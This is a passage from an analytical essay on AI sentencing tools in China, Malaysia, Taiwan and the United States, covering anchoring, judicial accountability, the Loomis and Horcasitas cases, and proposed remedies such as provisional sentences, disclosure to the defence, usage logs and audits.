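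The Shanghai High People's Court developed the 206 system with the technology company iFlyTek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, more than 400 officials from the courts, police and prosecution service advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to build in. At first, the system mainly checked that each case file contained all the required evidence. In 2019, a Shanghai police officer said that the system made it impossible for police to create false evidence. That is hard to believe, since a checklist can detect that a witness statement is missing but not that it is false. The sentencing function can't detect false evidence either, because it relies on the facts in the file.

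The legal scholars Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin studied the system for a journal article, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), and summarised their findings in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*. A sentence recommendation takes shape in five steps:

1. A prosecutor enters the details of the case.
2. The system searches a database of past judgments for similar cases.
3. It weighs more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.
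4. It suggests a sentence, which the prosecutor can use in a recommendation to the court.
5. The judge, who can also get suggestions from the system, decides.

The model learns from three figures in earlier case documents: the punishment that the statute allows, the benchmark punishment and the declared punishment. Chinese judges set the benchmark from the basic facts of the crime, such as the value of stolen goods. They then reach the declared punishment by adjusting the benchmark for circumstances such as a confession. By comparing the benchmark and declared punishments across many cases, a model can learn how much a confession usually reduces a sentence.

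The software's suggestion can influence a case long before a judge sees it. Wu and Lin report that 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which suspects admit guilt in return for leniency, and that prosecutors may show suspects the system's prediction while negotiating. A prosecutor might point to a predicted range of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if the suspect pleads guilty. A suspect with a reasonable defence could give it up because the prediction looks official.

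### Faster cases and more agreement

Using data from Shanghai's procuratorate, Wu and Lin found that cases handled with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

Neither comparison proves that the software caused the difference. If prosecutors used it mostly for routine thefts, those cases would have been quicker and less controversial anyway. But the software may well have raised the acceptance rate, because developers trained it on judges' past sentences, so it should be good at recommending sentences that judges will accept. A higher acceptance rate benefits suspects who plead guilty in return for a recommended sentence, because they are more likely to get it.

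Judges' acceptance of the software's recommendations doesn't show that the sentences are right. Victims in China often forgive an offender who has paid them compensation, and courts count forgiveness in the offender's favour. A model trained on those sentences will suggest shorter terms for offenders who could afford to pay than for poor offenders who are just as sorry. Judges who have always sentenced this way will accept its suggestions, and the acceptance rate will rise.

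Agreement between judge and prosecutor is also weak evidence when the two are not independent. A judge who consults the 206 system may see about the same number as the prosecutor did, so part of the agreement could come from both using the same software. Chinese law also tells courts that they should generally accept prosecutors' recommendations in plea cases, with exceptions such as when the sentence is clearly inappropriate. A judge may therefore accept a recommendation that he would not have chosen.

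Sprick reports in *AI for China's Courts* that language models tested on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, predicted sentences remarkably well but did much worse at citing or applying the relevant articles of law. A model can therefore match the sentences judges give without being able to do the legal reasoning that is supposed to produce them, though newer models may have closed that gap.

### Three concerns from Shanghai

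Wu and Lin's first concern is anchoring. They found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts justified a different sentence. This fits the evidence from Maryland's miscalculated guidelines. In Shanghai the effect can happen twice, because the software influences the prosecutor's recommendation, which then anchors the judge.

The second is that officials can evade responsibility. If a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor and the judge can blame the algorithm, its developer or each other. Wu and Lin warn that this could undermine China's efforts to hold judges accountable for their decisions.

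They call the third concern perhaps the most troubling. Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that anyone is using it. The companies that supply the technology treat its workings as trade secrets. Suppose the system recommends four years for a man who only kept watch during a robbery, because nobody entered his minor role. His lawyer could quickly correct the mistake if she could see the entries. Chinese defence lawyers have research software, such as Fa Xiaotao, which finds similar cases and shows how they ended. This helps them argue for a shorter sentence, but it doesn't show what the prosecutor's system left out.

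### Xiao Baogong and Jiangsu's warnings

China has no single sentencing program. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software as early as 2006. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes how courts and prosecutors across the country later built their own platforms in response to national policy. Findings from Shanghai may therefore not apply elsewhere.

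Some courts use very simple software. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects facts from a list, such as the blood alcohol level and the cost of any damage, and sees the average sentence in similar past cases. The Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System uses details of the case and earlier judgments to suggest a penalty to prosecutors and judges. Its name means "Little Judge Bao", after a Song dynasty official famous for his honesty. The Blavatnik School of Government says that users may reject the system's suggestions, and that there is little information about where courts use it and for which offences. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether it improves sentences.

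The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, has a platform that collects material from the case file, recommends similar cases and helps with the sentence. After the judge decides, it compares the actual sentence with the one it predicted and calculates a "deviance ratio". If the ratio is above a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

The choice of ratio and threshold strongly affects which sentences trigger a warning. Suppose the ratio is the gap divided by the predicted sentence, and the threshold is 30%. A judge who gives six months when the system predicted four deviates by 50% and triggers a warning. A judge who gives 12 years when it predicted ten deviates by 20% and does not, although this offender serves two extra years rather than two extra months. A warning could catch a typing error or an overlooked fact in either case. But the platform measures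 only the distance from past practice, so an unusually merciful sentence will trigger a warning as easily as a careless one.

The published description does not specify whether the warning goes only to the judge or also to the head of the court, who may influence the judge's career.

### Whether Chinese judges may ignore the software

Accounts conflict on how free judges in China are to reject AI recommendations. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* published an article by Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, about a report by Xu Jianfeng, the director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre. Xu wrote that the "smart court" system now reached the desk of every working judge. According to the article, AI had a role in every verdict and altered what it identified as human errors. In a stronger version that also spread in 2022, judges had to consult the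 AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

The Opinions that the court published that December, however, let judges decline to use AI. The Blavatnik School likewise says judges are free to disregard sentencing suggestions.

The software is clearly widespread. Sprick cites a 2023 report on Chinese courts in which 91% used smart sentencing tools and 97% used systems that automatically show judges similar cases. But a court can count as a user even if many of its judges rarely open the program, and the program can be connected to every desk without judges being required to consult it. Xu also had reason to emphasise the reach of the system he described, because his own office ran it.

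No known published national rule requires judges to consult sentencing software in every case or to justify rejecting the sentence it recommends. A narrower rule may have contributed to the confusion. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in certain situations, such as when the law on a point is unsettled. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judge must respond to it in the judgment. This duty to address precedent, which judges in many countries have, applies whether or not software found the case. Individual courts may have stricter internal rules.

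Judges who have a formal right to ignore the software may not feel free to do so. Sprick suggests that AI can be especially attractive in politically sensitive cases, because it seems to share the responsibility for a difficult decision. In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, a Chinese article on standardising sentences in the age of AI, Wang (2025) worries that technical assistance could turn into technical dominance.

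Workload is another source of pressure. In Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The court credits the increase to a language-model system that covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, the increase would cut the average time per case from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. The system may save enough work to offset this, but if it doesn't, judges will face the time pressure that Vos warned about.

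### The Malaysian pilot

Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a sentencing system in February 2020. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that it covered drug possession and rape. The company Sarawak Information Systems trained it on the two states' cases from 2014 to 2019. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told SoyaCincau (2020) that people in every jurisdiction complained about inconsistent sentences and that the system would make sentencing consistent.

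*Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021), a law dissertation at the University of Otago, draws on an interview with the courts' AI committee. The committee said that gathering the data, building the system and introducing it took about six months. The court enters aggravating and mitigating facts, and the software compares them with past cases and recommends a sentence. The court must then decide the sentence according to the usual legal principles. At the time of the interview, in August 2021, the system was available only for drug possession.

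The first hearing was unusually open. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that the software's recommendation was on a large screen in the courtroom when the magistrate followed it and sentenced an unemployed 26-year-old man to nine months. The courts also planned to tell lawyers and the accused the likely outcome before they decided whether to plead guilty, the Sarawak Tribune reported. This is fairer than the practice Wu and Lin describe in Shanghai, because the defence learns about the system too, but it puts similar pressure on someone who has a defence.

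On the first day, defence lawyer Hamid Ismail objected that AI "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing", according to Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence sentence two cases*. The magistrate replied that the AI would only assist her decision, using data from earlier cases. The Star's *Coded justice* (2020) also reported a claim that using the system violated Malaysia's Federal Constitution.

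The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) lists no court ruling on that claim, but it identifies provisions that could support a challenge. Article 5 forbids depriving anyone of liberty except in accordance with law, and Article 8 guarantees equality before the law. A challenge under Article 8 is more promising because of the system's inputs. A later version uses the offender's age, nationality, occupation and marital status as well as criminal record and the quantity of drugs. The company removed race from the algorithm, but nationality and occupation could still partly indicate it. An offender could also reasonably question why being foreign or unemployed should affect the length of a sentence.

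The best figure on how often judges followed the system comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. Its analysis, reported by Chandran, found that they followed the recommendation in a third of cases. Some gave lower sentences because of mitigating facts, and others gave higher ones. This is strong evidence against simple rubber-stamping, but it describes the early pilot and can't show how often judges would have chosen the recommended sentence anyway. The recommendation may have influenced even judges who departed from it. A judge who gave 12 months after seeing a recommendation of 10 might have given 18 without it. The institute also considered the five years of cases used as training data limited compared with the databases behind similar projects abroad (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2022).

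In July 2021, Malaysia began introducing the system in the lower courts of the peninsula, where most Malaysians live. The recommended ranges there were based on sentences from the states of Sabah and Sarawak. The extension may have made sentences more alike across the country, but only by applying those two states' sentencing practices to peninsular offenders.

Three reported cases show how judges have used the recommendations:

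| Case | Recommendation | Sentence | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020), 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021), causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025), 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

The magistrate in *Denis* said the extra two months were to deter other people. The High Court did not explain why it reduced the sentence, so nobody can tell whether it thought deterrence was a bad reason or preferred a lower figure. The offender in *Sukerdi* had seven times as much of the drug as the one in *Denis*, but the system recommended ten months for both. Differences in their records might explain that, or the difference between such small amounts may have little effect on sentences. Neither offender could find out why, because they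 had no access to the model.

In *Sukerdi*, the offender argued that the recommended ten months was excessive. The High Court found that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. The court was reviewing the magistrate's reasoning, so its decision offers little guidance on whether the software's figure was sound.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reported in July 2026 that Malaysian courts still use the system. Malaysia has no specific rules on AI in criminal proceedings, although the government planned to introduce a general AI bill later in 2026. In 2021 the model was confidential, and the AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the judiciary hoped to own it eventually so that defendants could see how it worked. Researchers from Sydney and the University of Malaya are studying the sentencing tools, according to the University of Sydney's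 *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), so there may soon be better evidence.

### Taiwan's sentencing information system

Taiwan's system is closer to the New South Wales database than to the Malaysian software. The user chooses an offence and selects facts that the Criminal Code treats as relevant to the sentence. The system finds matching judgments and shows the average, range and distribution of their sentences. A newer version also lets users search by how courts evaluated those facts.

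The distribution of past sentences gives a judge information that a single recommendation leaves out. Suppose the average sentence for a certain kind of drink-driving is four months. If nearly all the sentences were between three and five months, a judge who gives eight needs a good reason. If half were two months and half were six, nobody received four months, and the judge learns that colleagues disagree.

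The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, has added machine learning to this kind of search. PDIS's *Answering "why only a light penalty?" for drink-driving*, a government page, describes a "sentencing information aid" that uses it and was meant partly to help the public understand sentences that seem too lenient. The Judicial Yuan's *Policy Plans for 2026* (2025) keep the sentencing information system as a practical reference and include more research into which facts influence punishment, as well as further work on a draft sentencing law.

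Even a reference tool can raise constitutional problems. *人工智慧時代的司法韌性*, by Su (2026), a law professor at National Taiwan University, discusses how courts should adapt to AI. He distinguishes technology that helps courts do an existing job better from technology that may require them to redefine constitutional principles, and puts AI-assisted sentencing in the second group. He doubts that the newer sentencing information system is compatible with due process, equality and the principle that punishment should fit the crime. The due process concern is strongest if software decides which past cases count as similar, because a defendant may be unable to find out that it misread one. It would be weaker if both sides could see the matching judgments and argue about them.

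Taiwan has also developed software that drafts judgments. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Judicial Yuan had trained a language model on rulings from 1996 to 2021 to draft judgments in drink-driving and assisting-fraud cases. Judges would still determine the facts, the law and the sentence, according to Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*. The Taipei Times also reported objections from groups including the Taiwan Bar Association, which said the Judicial Yuan should first explain to the public how it would prevent mistakes and bias. These reports describe plans for a pilot, so they do not show how judges use such drafts.

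### What a departure costs the judge

The judge may lawfully choose a different sentence in all of these systems, but the practical cost of doing so varies:

| System | What the judge sees | When | Cost of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206, Shanghai | Similar cases, a suggested sentence and the prosecutor's recommendation | Before deciding, and often after a plea deal | No known formal penalty, but the judge may also have to reject the prosecutor's recommendation |
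| Xiao Baogong | A suggested penalty | Before deciding | No known formal penalty |
| Jiangsu | Similar cases, help with the sentence and possibly a warning | Before deciding, with the warning after the judge chooses a sentence | A warning if the gap is large enough |
| Malaysia | A recommended sentence or range | Before deciding | No formal penalty, but the offender may know the recommendation and appeal |
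| Taiwan | The average, range and distribution of past sentences | When the judge searches | None from the system |

In a Shanghai plea case, a judge who wants a different sentence may have to go against the software, the prosecutor and a deal the suspect has already accepted. In Jiangsu, a judge who expects a warning may choose a sentence just inside the threshold to avoid one. The platform would then record fewer deviations, and officials could mistake this for better sentencing.

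When the software's recommendation appears on a courtroom screen, a magistrate who gives a lower sentence may worry about looking soft, because everyone can see the difference. But the defence can also see the recommendation and argue against it, which it couldn't do if only the prosecutor and the judge knew the recommendation existed.

A Taiwanese judge can depart from past practice most easily, because the system never settles on one sentence.

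## Whether a judge who can overrule the software remains accountable

A judge who takes advice from software still passes the sentence, so a named person can always be held responsible for it. The Chinese, Brazilian and English rules all rely on this. But accountability also requires that the judge give reasons, that a higher court be able to correct the sentence, and that misconduct have consequences. A judge who approves every recommendation without reading it is formally responsible for the sentences but did not really decide them.

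### What accountability requires

Suppose software recommends four years in prison for a burglar, and one of those years is there only because the file includes a robbery committed by another man with the same name. The judge can protect the burglar from this mistake if four conditions hold:

1. The judge understands the advice well enough to know that an earlier robbery would raise the figure.
2. The judge has time to compare the list of convictions with the court records.
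3. The judge can reject the recommendation without harming his own career.
4. The judge gives reasons that an appeal court can check, so that if he misses the mistake, a higher court can still find it.

To meet the first condition, a judge should know what the software predicts, which facts it uses and leaves out, and how often it is wrong. He doesn't need to understand the mathematics, just as judges rely on psychiatrists' reports without having studied medicine. The fourth condition matters most when the others fail, and it depends on the judge saying what influenced him. If he says only that four years is appropriate "in all the circumstances", the appeal court may never learn that the robbery mattered.

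### How review can become a formality

Vos's judge, who has 1,000 machine recommendations to approve, clearly fails the second condition. Checking them at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Faster software makes the problem worse unless the court gives judges more time. Vos told Scottish judges in April 2026 that routine court decisions would be "informed or directed by machines" for economic reasons.

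When software makes fewer mistakes, each one can also be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a case file is a different task, but a judge who has seen 99 sound recommendations in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

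Briggs worries that judges who only review drafts will lose their skills, and medicine provides some evidence for this. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and colonoscopy is very different from sentencing. Still, if experienced doctors can lose some of their skill within months, Briggs's concern is reasonable.

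From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. Researchers attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of what supervisors would think.

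Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such failures are normal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and for suppliers to avoid blame. He would instead require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

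Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest an automated system, such as the one overseeing it, can absorb the blame for its failure. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to think an open valve was shut.

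A rule that makes judges "personally and entirely responsible" for AI-assisted decisions could have this effect, if the court buys the software, sets the caseload and then blames the judge. But judges are better protected than plant operators. They usually have more than a few minutes to decide, many have secure jobs, and in countries such as the United States people generally can't sue them over their rulings. The offender suffers most from a bad sentence. Albright's evidence on bail in Kentucky suggests that judges may also use the software to deflect blame, and Wu and Lin fear the same in Shanghai.

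Evidence that judges often override software is a serious reply to Green. Virginia's judges, for example, rejected more than half of the software's recommendations for leniency. They were plainly unlike the Polish clerks, perhaps because no supervisor could easily punish them. But frequent overrides show that judges felt free to disagree, not that they understood the score or could tell when it was wrong. They were also rejecting a number or a ticked box rather than a finished draft with persuasive reasons.

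### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

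The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years.

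Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he argued that using the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways:

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because the company kept its method secret | He saw the same report as the judge, could correct the 21 answers listed in it, and could argue that the score was wrong |
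| The score described a group, but he had a right to an individual sentence | This would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if it was one factor among several |
| The score took his sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so this made the score more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex |

The first answer is only partly convincing. Loomis could check whether he had 12 previous arrests, but he couldn't find out how much they had raised his score, because the company would not reveal the weights. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes the same problem in the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose parole board turned him down after seeing his COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a wrong answer in his assessment, but without the weights he couldn't prove that it had made a difference. Knowing the inputs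 is useful, but a person also needs to see how changing an answer changes the score.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

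These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether probation would be safe, but not when deciding whether to send the offender to prison. For Loomis, these were almost the same decision, because an offender who can't safely be given probation will normally go to prison.

Loomis lost because the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record and had done badly on supervision before. But he was defending his own sentence, and nobody can reliably know what they would have decided without seeing the score. If courts accept such assurances, a judge can protect almost any use of a score from appeal by pointing to the offender's record, which will usually support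 a high score.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is sensible in principle, but an appeals court can apply it only if it knows how much the score influenced the judge.

### Whether warnings help

The court also ordered that every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge of the following:

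- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

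A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that these warnings are unlikely to make judges much more sceptical. The warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, and judges lack the information to evaluate the tool and are under pressure to use it. For example, a judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about race doesn't learn how large the racial difference was or whether to adjust the score for the offender in court.

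Psychological research also suggests that warnings do little to prevent anchoring. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that an irrelevant number still influenced people who had been warned about anchoring. A warning can still help by giving a defence lawyer five points to raise, but only if the lawyer has the time and knowledge to raise them.

The appeal judges themselves found COMPAS hard to understand. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The lawyers even disagreed about how it used an offender's sex. Northpointe had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused without explanation, although Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That is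 a stronger safeguard than a standard warning because an appeal court could see whether the judge had understood the tool.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, as the ABA Journal notes, so the decision remains binding only in Wisconsin.

### *State v. Horcasitas*

An Arizona appeal court was much stricter about another use of AI at sentencing. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Michigan Public (2025) reported that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing. Pelkey's family then played an AI-generated video in which a likeness of him, using his voice, told the court and Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. The likeness began by saying that it was an AI recreation.

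Judge Todd Lang called the video "genuine" and said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day, according to the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He then sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years, more than prosecutors had asked for.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The lawyer Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video but found the recreation unreliable, because it presented what his sister imagined as if he had said it. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected at the hearing, so he could win only by showing a fundamental error. The appeal judges couldn't tell exactly how the video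 had affected the sentence, but they concluded that Lang had relied on it and that this had made the hearing unfair.

The video's effect is unclear. A message of forgiveness would normally help an offender, but Horcasitas got the longest sentence available. Perhaps the video made Pelkey's death feel more real to the judge. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge, but also that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes passages of the opinion that contain several remarks about the video.

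*Horcasitas* shows that a higher court can correct a judge's reliance on AI material, even when nobody objected at the time. But the video was a statement made on a victim's behalf, not advice about the sentence. Lang had also said in open court how much he valued it, and if he had only thanked the family, Horcasitas would have had a much weaker appeal. Judges who want to avoid reversal could learn from this to keep quiet about what influenced them.

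The two courts also took different views of warnings. The Wisconsin judges expected written cautions to make the score safe to use. According to Bot Mutiny, the Arizona judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error", even though the video was openly labelled as AI. The problems were different, since a risk score is not a false claim to speak for a dead man. But the Arizona judges also made the point that people can know something is artificial and still be swayed by it, and this applies to scores too.

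Appeals are also limited in what they can correct. According to Gault, Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales plans to read the words from the video aloud herself. That makes clear whose words they are, but Lang can't forget the video or the sentence he gave the first time.

### AI drafts in Los Angeles

In March 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that some judges of the Los Angeles County Superior Court were testing an AI program called Learned Hand. They upload the case documents, and the program organises the arguments, identifies disputed facts and drafts a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. Kralik (2026) reports in *Keep humans on the bench* that it can handle civil motions and requests for relief after a criminal conviction. There is no report that it has drafted criminal sentences.

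Court officials say that judges must review and edit the drafts, and the presiding judge promised that the program would not compromise their independence. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and a judge who would speak only anonymously both worried that a draft could predispose judges to its result. Kralik, who retired from the same court, finds the judge's anonymity worrying. He says he can speak openly because nobody can now reassign him to a courthouse far from home. If serving judges fear consequences for criticising the program, some may also fear consequences for not using it.

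The company compares its product to a law clerk. Kralik replies that a judge can train a clerk in his own approach and learn when to trust the clerk's work. Kralik has thrown away drafts by some research attorneys and relied on others. A judge could learn a program's strengths and weaknesses too, but the supplier may update it at any time.

A tentative ruling has one advantage over a draft that only the judge sees, which is that the parties can argue against it before it becomes final. A court could let them do the same with a proposed sentence, as long as it told them that software had written the draft. Otherwise, a defence lawyer wouldn't know to look for an invented fact.

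### A provisional sentence before the advice

One remedy for anchoring is to have the judge hear the case, write down a provisional sentence and only then see the recommendation. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of this order in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024). Their participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment either before or after giving their own. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it first. The study didn't involve judges or sentencing decisions.

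This would also give appeal courts evidence they lacked in *Loomis* of what the judge would have done without the score. If a judge wrote down 30 months, saw a recommendation of 48 and imposed 42, the record would show a change of 12 months for him to explain. If he stayed at 30, an offender could hardly complain that the software had increased the sentence.

Having judges commit to a number before they see the software's advice would take extra time, and they may then be too reluctant to change it even when the advice is good. The court would also have to keep the advice out of everything the judge reads first. In Wisconsin, the score was attached to the pre-sentence report. In Shanghai, the prosecutor's recommendation may already reflect the software's figure, so hiding the software from the judge would achieve little. Where courts can control the order, though, this is probably the most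 useful of the remedies, because it reduces the influence of bad advice and records whatever influence remains.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A recommendation of 36 to 60 months leaves the judge more discretion than a recommendation of 48 months, and the single number would be falsely precise if the software can't determine which sentence in that range is best. But ranges also anchor judges, as Maryland's miscalculated guidelines did.

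Ranges would therefore help only a little with accountability. A distribution of past sentences, like the one in Taiwan's system, would help more, especially if the judge can also see why some offenders got 36 months and others 60.

### Reasons for following the advice

Many systems require judges to explain their decision only when they depart from the software's recommendation. This makes agreeing easier, especially at the end of a long day. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

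Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. A judge who has to defend following a score may likewise check it more carefully.

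The danger is that a judge could paste a stock phrase such as "I have considered the assessment and find it reliable" into every judgment, or have a language model write longer and more convincing reasons after the decision. More specific questions would be harder to answer without thinking. The judge could be required to name the most important fact the software left out, say whether it changed the sentence, and explain how the recommendation serves the purposes of punishment. An appeal court could compare those answers with the case file.

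### Disclosure to the defence

The offender has the strongest reason to look for mistakes and often knows the facts best. American courts already recognise this for other evidence. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on confidential information the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain". Wisconsin courts later applied the same reasoning to less severe sentences.

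A court that uses software should therefore show the defence the recommendation, the facts that went into it and the most important facts that were left out. The defence should also be able to change an entry and see the new result, which would have let Rodríguez show whether the error in his case mattered. A government can require this access in its contract when it buys the software. Suppliers may object that this exposes trade secrets, but the code need not be published.

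It is harder to say how much judges should disclose about their own use of a language model. Briggs asks whether they should have to disclose routine help with drafting, and calls for complete transparency to the public about how far AI assists or replaces judges. A judge doesn't need to disclose using AI to correct spelling, but the defence needs to know if a model assessed the offender, proposed a sentence or drafted the reasons, because a mistake in any of these could change how long someone spends in prison.

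Disclosure helps an offender only if the defence lawyer can use it. A public defender with dozens of cases may not have time to test a score, and an offender who has accepted a plea deal may be unwilling to reopen it. Courts that save money with the software could spend some of the savings on experts for the defence.

### Usage logs

An automatic log, like the one Brazil requires, can show that a judge used AI even if the judgment doesn't mention it. A more detailed log could record what the judge asked, when the recommendation appeared, which parts of a draft the judge changed and when the judge approved it. If the log showed that the judge opened a 300-page file and a recommendation two minutes before signing the sentence, an appeal court would have good reason to doubt that the judge had decided the case.

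Longer times are weaker evidence, because a judge can leave a document open during lunch. A log also covers only the court's own system. Vos thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that some judges will use language models outside the official guidance, and if a judge does that on a personal phone, the court's records won't show it.

Detailed logs would also let officials monitor judges. A ministry could use them to find out which judges reject its software most often. Access should therefore be limited to appeal courts and an independent body that investigates complaints, and should exclude whoever decides on promotions.

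### Audits of overrides

An audit that examined only overrides would miss the bad recommendations that judges followed. Suppose judges follow 900 recommendations and override 100. If 5% of the sentences that follow the advice are clearly wrong, and 20% of the overrides are, then following the advice produces 45 wrong sentences and overriding it produces 20. The audit would miss more than two-thirds of the wrong sentences, even though overrides are wrong four times as often.

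Auditors should therefore draw random samples from both groups and give the files to experienced judges who don't know what the software recommended. Those judges could identify false facts, legal errors and sentences that none of them would defend. They will often disagree about whether two years or three was right, so an audit can't measure small errors in severity. Auditors could also use methods like those of Angelova and colleagues to test whether overrides improve on the tool's predictions of reoffending.

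Some governments would resist publishing the results for each judge. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or compare how they decide cases. An audit could still publish figures for a whole court and show each judge their own results privately, which might help judges learn without exposing them to political pressure.

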